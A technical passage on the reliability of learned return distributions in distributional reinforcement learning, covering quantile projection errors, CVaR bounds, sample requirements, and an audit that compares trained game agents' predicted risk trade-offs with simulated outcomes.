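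Rowland and colleagues proved that, however many quantiles an agent stores, one of them will be badly wrong in some environment. In their example, it is the median. One next state nearly always gives a return of 1, another nearly always gives −1, and both occasionally give 0, too rarely to affect any stored quantile. The start state leads to the −1 state slightly more than half the time, so its learned median is −1. The true distribution includes the rare zeros, which cover its midpoint, so the true median is 0.

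A bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance does carry over to CVaR, but only after division by α. If q(t) and q′(t) are the true and learned quantiles at level t, then

error in CVaR = (1/α) |∫₀^α (q(t) − q′(t)) dt| ≤ (1/α) ∫₀¹ |q(t) − q′(t)| dt

where the last integral is the distance. With the bound of 50 and α at 5% this comes to 1,000, five times the range of returns. To guarantee a 5% CVaR within 1 by this route, the agent would have to store 200,000 quantiles.

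Marthe and colleagues applied the same reasoning to undiscounted episodes of H steps. Their bound on the Wasserstein-1 distance is H times the range of returns, divided by twice the number of quantiles. Since the range usually grows with H, the bound usually grows with the square of the episode length.

The bound was tested on a chain of 70 steps, each paying 0 or 1 on a fair coin flip, where the exact distribution is easy to compute. With 1,000 quantiles, the bound on the distance between the learned and exact distributions is 70 × 70 / 2,000 = 2.45, reported to be about twice the actual distance. For CVaR, the bound is 24.5 at α = 10% and 9.8 at α = 25%. It had to be scaled down by a factor of five to be plotted beside the measured errors. The theory correctly predicted that the errors would grow quadratically, but its CVaR bound was several times too pessimistic. The test used 1,000 quantiles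 and included no rare disasters and no α below 10%.

Exponential utility can be far more sensitive than CVaR. Marthe and colleagues note that the factor that converts distance into error grows exponentially with the range of returns. For example, one return might always be 0, and another might be −100 once in 10,000 times and 0 otherwise. The Wasserstein-1 distance between them is 0.01 and their 5% CVaRs differ by 0.2, but their exponential utilities with λ = −0.1 differ by 11.6. Exponential utilities are the only family of continuous risk-averse objectives that a planner can optimise exactly, but a tiny error in the learned distribution can change their values a great deal.

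### A quantile that learns from itself

Bootstrapping can also produce a lasting error at the ends of the distribution. Rowland and colleagues found this in an environment with two states, with rewards of 2 in one and −1 in the other at each step, and γ = 0.9. The highest conceivable return is 20, which would require staying in the better state forever, an event with probability zero. Yet with two stored quantiles, the learned distribution puts half its probability on 20. The upper quantile bootstraps from itself, and 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20, so the update never moves it. The overestimate also affects the other quantiles, which bootstrap from this one. With 100 quantiles the overall fit is very close, but one quantile is still at 20.

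The same thing happens at the lowest quantile. Suppose a state gives a reward of −1 at every step, and the episode continues there with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends. Again γ is 0.9, so an endless episode would return −10. An agent with 200 quantiles assigns probability 0.5% to its lowest value θ. The update turns this value into −1 + 0.9θ, with probability 0.6 × 0.5% = 0.3%. This is more than 0.25%, the level of the lowest quantile, so that quantile depends only on its own previous value and settles at −10.

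| Quantiles stored | Lowest level | Learned lowest quantile | True lowest quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25% | −10 | −7.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | −10 | −8.33 |

With 200 quantiles, the second-lowest is exactly right at −6.51. The error in the lowest quantile adds only about 0.3 of error to a 5% CVaR, which averages ten quantiles. But reading the lowest quantile as "the worst that realistically happens" gives a wrong answer, here one that is too pessimistic, and more training does not correct it.

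Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, make the stricter assumptions that rewards vary continuously and that every value in their range is possible. They show that the error in every quantile, including the lowest, then shrinks to zero as the agent stores more quantiles. The result doesn't cover either example above, because their rewards are fixed numbers. It also doesn't cover a fixed penalty for a crash, which is how designers often represent disasters.

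### Too few quantiles

The midpoint levels of m stored quantiles start at 1/(2m). With 51 quantiles, only the lowest is below the 1% level, at 0.98%. To register an outcome of probability p, an agent needs at least 1/(2p) quantiles, which is 500 for a one-in-a-thousand event and 500,000 for one in a million. Even then, the estimate of the event's frequency is crude, because each of 500 quantiles represents 0.2% of the probability, twice that of a one-in-a-thousand event.

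A five-state problem from the 2019 paper shows how coarse storage can affect a decision. At the start state the agent picks one of two actions, each leading by its own path to a single random reward. There is no other randomness and no discounting. The first action's reward has an exponential distribution with density exp(−x) for x above 0, so it is never negative and has mean 1. The second action's reward has the mirror image of that distribution, with a long lower tail, shifted so that its highest value is 1.85. (The paper prints this density as exp(x + 1.85), which doesn't integrate to one; it should be exp(x − 1.85).) The second reward's mean is 0.85, so the first action is better on average, and it is also far better in the lower tail.

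With three quantiles, at levels 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, the stored values are 0.18, 0.69 and 1.79 for the first action, and 0.06, 1.16 and 1.67 for the second. Their averages are 0.89 and 0.96. The agent wrongly picks the second action because its quantiles leave out the first action's large gains and the second action's large losses.

| Stored | Mean, first action | Mean, second action | 5% CVaR, first action | 5% CVaR, second action |
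|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distribution | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.03 | −2.15 |
| 3 quantiles | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 51 quantiles | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.03 | −2.00 |
| 200 quantiles | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.03 | −2.11 |

C51's format produces the same error in the paper's test, where its three values are 0, 1 and 2. It clips everything outside that range, which gives means of 0.86 and 1.01. The expectile method that Rowland and colleagues propose learns both means correctly.

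Three quantiles are unrealistically few, and five would have been enough to choose the better action. For the smooth tails in the table, 200 quantiles get within 2% of the true CVaR, which is fairly reassuring. This works because the gap between neighbouring quantiles in a smooth tail is a fair guide to the values between and beyond them. But a separate cluster of disastrous outcomes below the lowest quantile level does not change the stored quantiles, so they cannot reveal it.

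Adding more statistics also doesn't help if the update uses them incorrectly. On the 15-state chain where naive expectiles collapsed, Rowland and colleagues measured the Wasserstein-1 distance between the learned and true return distributions. Adding expectiles always reduced this distance when the agent built a proper distribution before each update, but not when it skipped that step. The pattern was the same with uniform and bell-shaped rewards at the goal. Only ten of their 1,000 reference episodes make up the worst 1%, so the test gives little evidence about the far tail.

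### Too few rare events

So far the agent has known every probability exactly. A learning agent has to estimate them from experience. If an outcome has probability 0.001 and the agent visits the state 1,000 times, the chance that it never sees the outcome is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000, an agent has about a 37% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 visits and about the same chance of seeing it exactly once. In the remaining 26% of cases, the agent sees it at least twice and overestimates the risk by a factor of two or more. About 3,000 visits give a 95% chance of seeing the outcome at least once. To estimate its frequency with a standard error of 20%, the agent needs about 25 sightings, or 25,000 visits.

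For returns that vary continuously, the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of a quantile estimated from n independent returns is

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the probability density at the quantile. The numerator is the uncertainty about what share of returns lies below a given point. Dividing by the density converts this into uncertainty about the return. In a thin tail, one has to move a long way to cover even a little more probability, so a small error in the share becomes a large error in the quantile.

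With 10,000 samples from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 0.13 at the median, 0.21 at the 5% level, 0.37 at 1% and 0.94 at 0.1%. The error grows faster in heavier tails. If the probability of a loss greater than x falls as 1/x², moving from the 1% level to the 0.1% level multiplies the standard error by 10, compared with 2.5 for the normal distribution.

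The formula fails where the distribution has a gap, as in gamble B, which pays −98 with probability 0.01 and 2 otherwise. With 1,000 samples, the estimated 1% quantile is −98 if at least ten of them are −98, and 2 if not. The two results are about equally likely.

QR-DQN's learning rule adds a delay of its own. Each sample moves a quantile by a limited step, however far away the target was. Because of this, Rowland and colleagues could prove that the rule converges on a table of states even if rewards have infinite variance. The drawback is that a catastrophic loss pulls no harder than a mild one. Suppose the lowest of 200 quantiles starts at 2 for gamble B and has to reach −98. With a step size of 0.01, which Rowland and colleagues use in one of their examples, it moves on average by

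0.01 × (0.0025 − 0.01) = −0.000075

per visit, so the journey takes about 1.3 million visits. A median that started 100 away from its target would need about 20,000. If the disaster had a probability of exactly 0.25%, any value between −98 and 2 would count as a correct lowest quantile, and the estimate could wander among them indefinitely.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe the same weak pull on extreme quantiles but show that smaller random noise in those quantiles partly offsets it. With well-chosen shrinking step sizes, the largest quantile error after T updates of each state is at most of order √(m/T), apart from logarithmic factors, where m is the number of quantiles. An agent that goes from 50 quantiles to 200 therefore needs about four times as many updates for the same guarantee. Their simulation used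 seven quantiles, the lowest at the 7% level, so it tested the rate of convergence but not the far tail.

Whether the extra quantiles require more data depends on how one measures the error. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the sampling error in the Wasserstein-1 distance need not grow with the number of quantiles, because each additional unstable quantile carries less weight. If the density of the rewards stays above some positive floor, the error in even the worst quantile does not grow either. But if the density fades to zero at the ends of the range, the error can grow with the number of quantiles under distances that give more weight to the largest errors. Cheng and Zhang construct a two-state problem where no estimator can avoid this. When the tails are thin, a given amount of data can therefore yield good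 accuracy on average but poor accuracy at the extremes.

All these rates describe the distance to the distribution the update converges to, not to the true one. The confidence intervals in *Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) are also for the quantiles of that limiting distribution. With enough data they become very narrow, but they can still exclude the true quantile because they don't account for the projection error.

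### Extrapolating the tail

One response to scarce data is to assume a shape for the tail. Extreme value theory supplies a candidate. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a threshold follow an approximately generalised Pareto distribution once the threshold is far enough out. The probability of exceeding the threshold by more than x is then

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. An agent can estimate these two numbers from moderately bad outcomes and extrapolate to worse ones that it has hardly seen.

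*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) argues for using extreme value theory because an agent can learn the bulk of the return distribution from ordinary sampling but not its rare extremes. *EX-DRL* (2024), a method for hedging financial losses, uses quantiles for the body of the distribution and a generalised Pareto tail below a threshold, then builds training targets from the combined distribution. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same theory to agents with safety constraints.

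How far one can extrapolate depends heavily on ξ. Suppose an agent has 1,000 returns and sets the threshold at the 5% quantile, which is −10, leaving 50 returns for the fit. If σ is 5 and ξ is 0.2, the estimated 0.1% quantile is about −40. But with 50 observations the standard error of ξ is about 0.17, and changing ξ by one standard error, with σ unchanged, moves the estimate to about −31 or −54. The estimate is still more informative than the worst return in the sample, as long as the assumed shape is right.

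The shape is right only if mild and severe losses come from the same process. This may be true of market losses, where a crash could be a larger version of a bad day. It isn't true of a robot that usually loses a little time and very occasionally falls down the stairs, because data on lost time give no information about the fall. With gamble B, an agent that hasn't yet seen the −98 has only returns of 2, so it has no tail to fit. With bootstrapping, an agent that builds its targets from a fitted tail also passes any misfit back to earlier states.

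### What a simulator makes possible

The most encouraging result assumes a simulator that can produce any number of next states from any state on request. For this setting, Rowland and colleagues proved in 2024 that learning whole return distributions is essentially no harder than learning their means. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and every learned distribution should be within ε of the truth in Wasserstein-1 distance. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples per state that suffices is

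1 / (ε²(1 − γ)³)

and no method can do substantially better in the worst case, even if it only has to estimate the mean. Their algorithm counts how often each transition occurs in the samples, treats these frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves directly for the distributions that C51's format would settle on. It needs at least 4/((1 − γ)²ε²) + 1 bins. More bins require more computation but no more samples.

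At γ = 0.99, where returns lie between 0 and 100, keeping the error to at most 1 takes on the order of a million samples per state and about 40,000 bins, whereas C51 uses 51 bins.

A distance of 1 is a good result for most purposes, but it still allows the learned distribution to leave out a 1% chance of losing 100 altogether, since moving 1% of the probability by 100 is a distance of exactly 1. Such an omission changes the 5% CVaR by 20. To guarantee CVaR within 1, ε has to be no larger than α, so both requirements grow as 1/α²:

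| Target: error of at most 1 in | ε | Samples per state, order of magnitude | Bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 million | 40,000 |
| 5% CVaR | 0.05 | 400 million | 16 million |
| 1% CVaR | 0.01 | 10 billion | 400 million |

These numbers are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary for CVaR. The conversion from distance to CVaR assumes that all of the error is in the tail. If complete episodes are simulated, about a fraction α of them fall in the worst α of outcomes. This suggests that the number needed grows roughly as 1/α, which is a factor of 20 at the 5% level instead of 400. The optimality result therefore applies to the distribution as a whole and does not establish the best possible rate for CVaR at small α.

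Theoretical guarantees have assumed more samples for stricter distances. *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives a number of samples sufficient for an error of ε in the p-Wasserstein distance, which weights large quantile errors more heavily as p rises. Up to logarithmic factors, that number is 1/(ε^(2p)(1 − γ)^(2p+2)) for each state and action. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 100 million for p = 1 and a trillion for p = 2. The 2024 result lowered the p = 1 figure to a million.

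Rowland and colleagues also compared formats on several small environments, including one with five states and randomly drawn transitions. They ran each setting 30 times with up to a million samples per state. Quantiles were generally more accurate when γ was low and the agent stored few numbers, because they can move to where the returns are. C51's format was generally more accurate, and faster, when γ was closer to 1 or the agent stored more numbers. They scored both formats by Wasserstein-1 distance, so the ranking might differ for 1% CVaR.

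These results depend heavily on the simulator, which can supply a million samples from a rarely visited state as easily as from the start state. If the policy reaches a state once in a thousand episodes, an agent that learns by acting would need about a billion episodes to visit it a million times. The simulator must also produce the disaster at the right frequency.

### What a network adds

None of these bounds applies to neural networks. A table stores separate numbers for each state, but a network shares its weights across all states, so it can give similar predictions for states that look alike. Suppose two equally common states look nearly the same, and disaster follows 10% of the time in one and never in the other. A network that fails to tell them apart learns a 5% chance for both. This prediction is accurate on average over visits, but it understates the risk in the dangerous state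 by half. Neither more quantiles nor more visits in the same proportions would correct the error. Researchers have investigated how large such errors are in practice by comparing trained agents' predictions with simulated outcomes.

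## Audits of trained agents: learned risk compared with simulated outcomes

Researchers can test a trained network directly by saving a game state in a simulator, restarting from it thousands of times, and comparing the returns with the distribution the network predicted. Prasad did this for 33 trained agents in an audit revised in November 2026, and knew of no earlier audit that tested deep agents state by state.

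The audit checks differences in risk between actions, because an error that affects all actions equally doesn't change the agent's choice. It is therefore a weak test of whether a predicted 5% quantile is itself correct, which matters to anyone who uses the prediction as an alarm.

### Measuring a predicted trade-off

In each state, Prasad took the two actions with the highest predicted means and calculated

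excess = W₁(Z₁, Z₂) − |μ₁ − μ₂|

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance between their predicted return distributions and μ₁ and μ₂ are the means. If one action is at least as good at every quantile, all the gaps between quantiles point the same way. Their average size then equals the gap in means, and the excess is zero. Anyone who prefers higher returns can take that action, whatever their attitude to risk. If each action is better at some quantiles, the gaps partly cancel in the means but not in the distance, so the excess is positive.

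For the earlier choice between A (a sure 1) and B (2 with probability 0.99, −98 with probability 0.01), the distance is 1.98 and the means are equal, so the excess is 1.98. If every outcome of B were 3 higher, the distance would be 4.92 and the gap in means 3, so the excess would be 1.92. If every outcome of B were 100 higher, B would beat A at every quantile and the excess would be zero.

A positive excess means that a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one could choose differently, though they may still make the same choice. It can occur without any risk of disaster, because the measure treats the upper and lower tails alike.

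### How the audit worked

Prasad trained agents on three games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games on a 10-by-10 grid. There were five training runs of QR-DQN for each game and three each of C51 and IQN. The games are random in two ways: new objects appear unpredictably, and 10% of the time the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. For each run, the procedure was as follows:

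1. Let the trained agent play, with 5% of its actions chosen at random, and collect 2,000 different states.
2. Rank the states by predicted excess and pick 49 of them, seven from each of seven bands of the ranking. Two of these bands cover the top 2%.
3. For each of the two best actions, restart the game 2,000 times from saved copies, force that action once, and then follow the agent's usual policy until the game ends or 1,000 steps have passed.
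4. Compute the excess from the simulated returns and compare it with the prediction.

Prasad counted a prediction as refuted if it was above the 97.5th percentile of the simulated excess, calculated by repeatedly resampling the simulated returns to allow for sampling noise. Prasad counted a trade-off as confirmed if the simulated excess was larger than noise alone would produce. To measure that noise, Prasad split the returns of a single action into random halves and computed the excess between them. This test could typically detect trade-offs larger than about 0.07. Both tests corrected for the number of states, with the aim of keeping false findings to about 10% of those reported in each game.

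A refuted prediction was too large, but the trade-off it described may still exist. In one control experiment, Prasad confirmed a real trade-off in all 93 states with a gamble of a certain size, including four where Prasad also refuted the predictions.

Two earlier versions of the audit had produced wrong results. In the first, copying a game also copied its random number generator, so every restart played out identically. Each true return distribution therefore looked like a single value, so all the predicted risk looked false. Prasad noticed the error only because a game with random events had become deterministic.

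The second version of the audit used 200 restarts and counted a prediction as confirmed if the simulated excess was above a small fixed threshold. But the excess can't be negative, so sampling noise makes it positive even when both samples come from the same distribution. In one highly variable Breakout state, this noise averaged about 0.07 with 200 restarts and exceeded 0.22 one time in twenty. The second version confirmed two-thirds of the predictions, and all of these confirmations were due to noise. Anyone who checks a learned distribution against a simulator could make either mistake, and the two mistakes bias the conclusion in opposite directions.

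### Most of the strongest predictions were wrong

The table shows the share of predicted trade-offs that Prasad refuted, first in the top 2% of each agent's ranking and then in the rest of the audited states.

| Agent | Breakout: top 2% / rest | Seaquest: top 2% / rest | Asterix: top 2% / rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% / 20% | 84% / 15% | 66% / 5% |
| C51 | 81% / 10% | 95% / 16% | 57% / 5% |
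| IQN | 64% / 7% | 79% / 7% | 40% / 8% |

After correcting for multiple tests, Prasad did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 states. The average correlation between predicted and simulated excess was between −0.11 and 0.08 for every combination of agent and game.

In a fifth of QR-DQN's top-ranked Breakout states, the agent could no longer avoid failure, and every possible future gave the same return. In one of these states, the network still predicted clearly different distributions for the two actions, with an excess of 0.44.

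Small predictions are hard to refute because they rarely exceed the noise, so the lower refutation rates further down the ranking don't show that those predictions were better. To allow for this, Prasad randomly shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states of each run and repeated the test 1,000 times. On average, the test refuted 81% of the strongest predictions after shuffling, compared with 79% before.

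More training didn't make the predictions more accurate. For QR-DQN on Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of the strongest predictions after 500,000 training steps and 83% after 3 million, while the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, agents with higher scores did no better on the audit. The errors also differed from run to run. When Prasad gave the same state to agents trained separately on the same game, they typically reproduced only about 4% of a top-ranked excess.

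This suggests that much of the excess is training noise. If 2,000 states are ranked by predicted excess and each prediction has some random error, the top of the ranking will mostly contain states where the error happened to be large. Someone who sorts the predictions to find the riskiest decisions will therefore see the least reliable predictions first.

Hidden information could justify some of the predicted spread, since two situations that look identical to the agent may have different futures. Prasad checked this by comparing average returns across separate visits to the same observation. In states where these averages were similar, 80% of QR-DQN's strongest predictions in Breakout and 91% in Asterix were still refuted. Seaquest had only one state with similar averages.

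### How much real risk there was to find

Because a test that never confirms anything may be broken, Prasad built a control environment, a corridor of ten steps. At each step the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a coin flip that pays 0.5 plus or minus some amount. The two options have the same mean, so they differ only in risk. The observation includes the amounts for every step.

Here the same audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%), and the four exceptions were steps where the amount was zero. The correlation between predicted and simulated excess was 0.92. In at least 99% of the states where the simulations showed a clear difference, QR-DQN's predicted CVaR identified the safer action.

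The control shows that the audit can detect real risk and that QR-DQN can learn it in an easy case. The coin flip gives its reward immediately, so the agent can learn the difference between the actions from observed rewards, without many rounds of bootstrapping in which errors from projection and incomplete statistics accumulate.

Even in this easy case, the predictions were too small when the gambles were small. Prasad ran a second version with fainter gambles:

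| Amount at stake | Simulated excess | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.018 |
| 0.20 | 0.148 | 0.060 |
| 0.40 | 0.350 | 0.165 |

The network ranked the gambles correctly but understated each trade-off by more than half. The correct ranking lets the agent pick the safer of two actions with equal means, but the agent may choose wrongly when the riskier action also has a higher mean, because it then has to weigh the size of the risk against the gain.

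The MinAtar games seem to contain very few real trade-offs when the agent plays well, as Prasad acknowledges. The refuted predictions are still wrong, because they gave a large difference where the simulated difference was near zero. But the scarcity of trade-offs weakens two other results. If the true excess is close to zero everywhere, no prediction can correlate with it, and shuffling the predictions can't change how many are wrong. The near-zero correlations and the small difference made by shuffling (79% against 81%) therefore can't show whether these agents would have found real trade-offs in a game that had some.

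The absence of confirmations is also less conclusive than it looks. A state's p-value is the share of random splits that give an excess at least as large as the observed one. Prasad used 200 splits, so under the usual formula no p-value can be lower than 1/201. With 245 QR-DQN states per game, the correction accepts k findings only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most

0.10 × k / 245

At 1/201, this requires k to be at least 13. As many as 12 states in a game, or about 5% of those audited, could therefore have had real trade-offs without any being confirmed. The published figures fit this explanation. For a single run of 49 states, the same calculation gives a minimum of three, and three QR-DQN runs had three confirmations each when Prasad analysed the runs separately. All nine disappeared in the pooled analysis. More random splits would remove this limit with little extra computation.

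### Choosing the safer action

Prasad also tested whether the predictions help an agent choose between actions. The test used only the top-ranked states in which the two actions' simulated 10% CVaRs clearly differed. The table shows how often each rule picked the action that was safer in simulation.

| Agent | Breakout: by CVaR / by mean | Seaquest: by CVaR / by mean | Asterix: by CVaR / by mean |
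|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 81% / 44% | 34% / 63% | 52% / 48% |
| C51 | 65% / 71% | 28% / 56% | 36% / 57% |
| IQN | 79% / 42% | 51% / 49% | 47% / 73% |

In Breakout, choosing actions by QR-DQN's predicted CVaR led to an average shortfall of 0.20 in true CVaR relative to always picking the safer action, compared with 1.36 when choosing by the mean. In Seaquest, the shortfall was 0.65 when choosing by predicted CVaR and 0.30 when choosing by the mean. For C51, choosing by predicted CVaR did worse than choosing by the mean in all three games.

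The result that QR-DQN did worse than a coin flip in Seaquest comes from only about 35 states, judging by the reported p-value of 0.045. With nine combinations of agent and game, one such result could easily occur by chance. The evidence is stronger for the 25% CVaR, where the choice was right only 24% of the time (p = 0.0008). Both calculations treat states from the same training run as independent, which probably overstates the evidence.

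These percentages don't measure risk estimation alone. When two true return distributions don't cross, the safer action also has the higher mean, so an agent with accurate means would choose correctly without using the tail. The audit found hardly any crossings, so the 44% for choosing by the mean in Breakout suggests that the predicted means were often in the wrong order. QR-DQN's CVaR may have done better there because its errors happened to be smaller, rather than because it captured a risk that the mean missed.

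Someone running such an agent can't distinguish Breakout from Seaquest from its predictions. Prasad tried to identify refuted predictions using 13 features of the predicted distributions, such as their skew and how often they crossed, but these features did no better than the size of the excess alone.

### A larger Atari agent

Prasad repeated the audit on two publicly available QR-DQN agents that others had trained on full Atari games. For Breakout, the 14 strongest predictions were all refuted: the predicted excess averaged 0.184, and the simulated excess averaged 0.000. For Seaquest, the predictions were so small, averaging 0.021, that only two of the 14 could be refuted.

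These agents were trained without repeated actions, but during the audit the game repeated the previous action 25% of the time. Their predictions couldn't have reflected this randomness because it was absent from their training. Prasad presents the result as a measurement of the error's size, not as a replication. New agents trained with repeated actions did not reach competitive scores on the available hardware.

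The audit has one author and covers small games, but others can check it fairly easily. Prasad released the code, the trained agents and the simulated returns, and put the computing cost of the MinAtar experiments and the controls at under $9.

### Randomness and ignorance in one spread

A perfect return distribution contains only the environment's randomness, but the spread that a network predicts also depends on how little the network has learned. In *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Clements, Robaglia and colleagues (2019) give a way to separate the environment's randomness (aleatoric uncertainty) from the agent's ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

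Many different settings of a network's weights may fit the same data about equally well. Clements and colleagues consider the quantile estimates from all these possible networks together and split their total variance into two parts:

total variance = (average over quantile levels of the variance between networks) + (variance over quantile levels of the networks' average estimate)

The first part comes from ignorance and the second from the environment's randomness. With no data, nothing distinguishes one quantile level from another, so the second part is zero and all the spread comes from ignorance. With unlimited data, the networks agree and only the second part remains. A standard QR-DQN agent has only one network, so if its estimates in some state are 8, 10 and 12, we can't tell from them whether the return varies or the network hasn't converged.

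Comparing many networks would take a lot of computation, so Clements and colleagues use two. They estimate ignorance as half the average squared difference between the networks' quantiles, and the environment's randomness as the covariance of the two sets of quantiles. If one network gives quantiles of 0 and 10 and the other gives 2 and 12, the estimates are 2 for ignorance and 25 for randomness. These are sensible because both networks predict a wide spread and differ only slightly.

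The method can fail when both networks have learned a spread that doesn't exist. Suppose the return is always 10, but one network estimates the quantiles as 8, 10 and 12 and the other as 9, 10 and 11. The estimate of ignorance is 1/3 and the estimate of randomness is 4/3, although the true randomness is zero. Both networks' estimates rise with the quantile level, so their covariance can't be negative, and the method counts any false spread they share as randomness. Shared errors are likely with bootstrapping, because Clements and colleagues train both networks on targets built from their average prediction. They warn that if both networks overestimate every quantile, the ignorance estimate will probably be too low.

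An agent can also be most uncertain about the lower tail of the distribution, which matters most for safety. In one of their experiments, an agent decides whether to eat mushrooms, with an average reward of 1 for edible ones and −3 for toxic ones. For an edible mushroom, the partly trained agent was much less certain about the lower quantiles than the rest, because mistaking the mushroom's type would mainly change the low end of the distribution.

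In another experiment, the researchers tracked the ignorance estimate through one episode of Breakout. It rose sharply when the agent nearly missed the ball, and again when a display fault hid the ball behind some bricks. They suggest that such monitoring could help prevent accidents. A rise can show that a situation is unfamiliar, but it doesn't give the probability of a disaster. The researchers did not compare the predicted distributions in Breakout with simulated returns.

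The opposite mistake is to treat real randomness as ignorance. *Exploring Uncertainty in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Antonov and Dayan, 2024) studied this mistake in a small environment with two loops, each ending in a random reward. Agents that used the spread of their return distributions as a measure of how much they had left to learn kept overvaluing further exploration, because the spread never went away. Their estimates also fluctuated with each new sample.

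Antonov and Dayan propose a version of C51 that stores a weight instead of a probability for each possible return. The weights roughly count past observations. Weights of 1 and 99 give the first outcome a probability of 1%, as do weights of 10 and 990, but the standard error is about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second. This agent learned the shape of the return distribution steadily, and its estimated uncertainty fell nearly to zero.

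Despite its better estimates, the new agent took the best route less often than the ordinary C51-style agent (84% of episodes compared with 93%), though Antonov and Dayan don't consider the difference substantial. They also initialised every agent with the average return distribution over the environments the tests could draw from. A designer who faces an unknown hazard has no such starting point, and the weight on a disaster the agent has never experienced comes entirely from the designer's initial guess.

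### Attempts to repair the predictions

Since false spread differs between training runs, averaging several networks should reduce it. Prasad trained ensembles of five QR-DQN networks on shared experience, with each network using its own bootstrapped targets, and audited the average of their quantiles. Another group of agents followed the usual CVaR rule at the 25% level.

| Refuted, top 2% | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
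|---|---|---|---|
| One network from each ensemble | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Average of five networks | 81% | 98% | 57% |
| Agent trained to maximise CVaR | 98% | 95% | 88% |

Averaging helped in two of the games, and the Breakout ensembles produced eight confirmed trade-offs. Eight is the smallest nonzero total possible under the correction with 147 states, so a few strong results could have made the difference between zero and a dozen. The correlation with simulated excess stayed low, at 0.14 or less.

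Training for CVaR didn't make the predicted tails more accurate. This isn't surprising, because the agent still learns its estimates by the same bootstrapping and uses the same kind of estimate to choose actions. Choosing by noisy tail estimates may even favour actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Ensembles can also measure ignorance by how much their members disagree. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan, 2023) combines networks that represent distributions in different formats, such as C51's fixed values and QR-DQN's quantiles. The different formats lead the networks to generalise differently to unfamiliar states, which makes their disagreement more informative. But all the members train towards the same target, a mixture of their predictions, so when they agree, they have learned that target, which may still be wrong.

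Zanger and colleagues define the uncertainty at a state as the ensemble members' disagreement there, measured in Wasserstein-1 distance, plus the discounted uncertainty at the next state, so disagreement is passed backwards like a reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, disagreement of 0.1 at every step would add up to 10. In theory, when the one-step errors are known exactly, this total is an upper bound on the distance to the distribution the ensemble would eventually converge to. The bound doesn't cover the distance to the true return distribution, because the distribution the ensemble converges to has projection errors of its own.

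The method was designed for exploration, so the agent seeks out states with high uncertainty. It did better than earlier methods on most of the tasks tested. A cautious agent could avoid those states instead, which would guard against unfamiliar situations but not against a familiar one whose risk all the ensemble members get wrong.

Prasad also tried recalibration, which corrects predictions after training. Prasad fitted the best rule for converting predicted excess into simulated excess without changing the order of the states, using some states to fit the rule and others to test it. In the control corridor, recalibration kept nearly all the real trade-offs. In MinAtar, it reduced the refuted share of the strongest predictions to 11–37%, but only by shrinking those predictions to 12–22% of their original size.

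Prasad's conclusion that the predictions contain no usable information about risk goes further than the evidence supports for MinAtar. Where real trade-offs are rare, the best correction is to shrink every prediction towards zero, even for a network that would have recognised them. The experiment shows that recalibration can remove false alarms if the auditor has enough simulated outcomes, although an auditor with that many outcomes has less need of the network's prediction.

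A last experiment trained QR-DQN networks directly on simulated returns from about 24 states per run, without bootstrapping. The average Wasserstein-1 distance between predicted and simulated returns fell from 2.11 to 0.45 on those states and from 2.13 to 1.12 on other states. The network can therefore represent the true distributions much better than it does after ordinary training. On the other states, however, the share of refuted trade-offs rose slightly, from 25% to 33%. A trade-off is a small difference between two predictions, and errors of about 1 in each prediction can easily hide a difference of 0.1.

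### Distributions that are too narrow

Prasad found risk differences that didn't exist. Other comparisons with simulated returns found the opposite error, in which the predicted distribution loses its spread.

*Value Flows* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions with the returns of 5,000 recorded trajectories. C51 produced a noisy distribution with several peaks, while CODAC, a distributional method that learns from a fixed dataset, collapsed to a single peak. Their method uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into samples of the return in a series of small steps.

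A year later, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *Value Forcing* that earlier flow methods also often collapse towards a single value, particularly when data is limited. They traced one cause to the update used in *Value Flows*. Every state's distribution starts as pure noise with variance 1. The update multiplies the next state's noise by γ, which reduces its variance to γ², or 0.98 at γ = 0.99. If nothing replaces the lost variance, 100 exact updates would leave only 13% of the original. Zheng and colleagues replaced it by adding fresh noise with variance 1 − γ², and reported much more accurate distributions. Their versions of C51 and IQN also gave distributions that were shifted or too concentrated.

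A predicted return distribution can have the right mean even when its spread has collapsed. *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences* (2026) tested several training objectives on a chain of states where only the last one gives a reward. Training with the Wasserstein-2 distance, which squares the gaps between quantiles before averaging them, could shrink the spread of the predicted distribution to almost nothing. The predicted mean still stayed close to the means from the objectives that worked.

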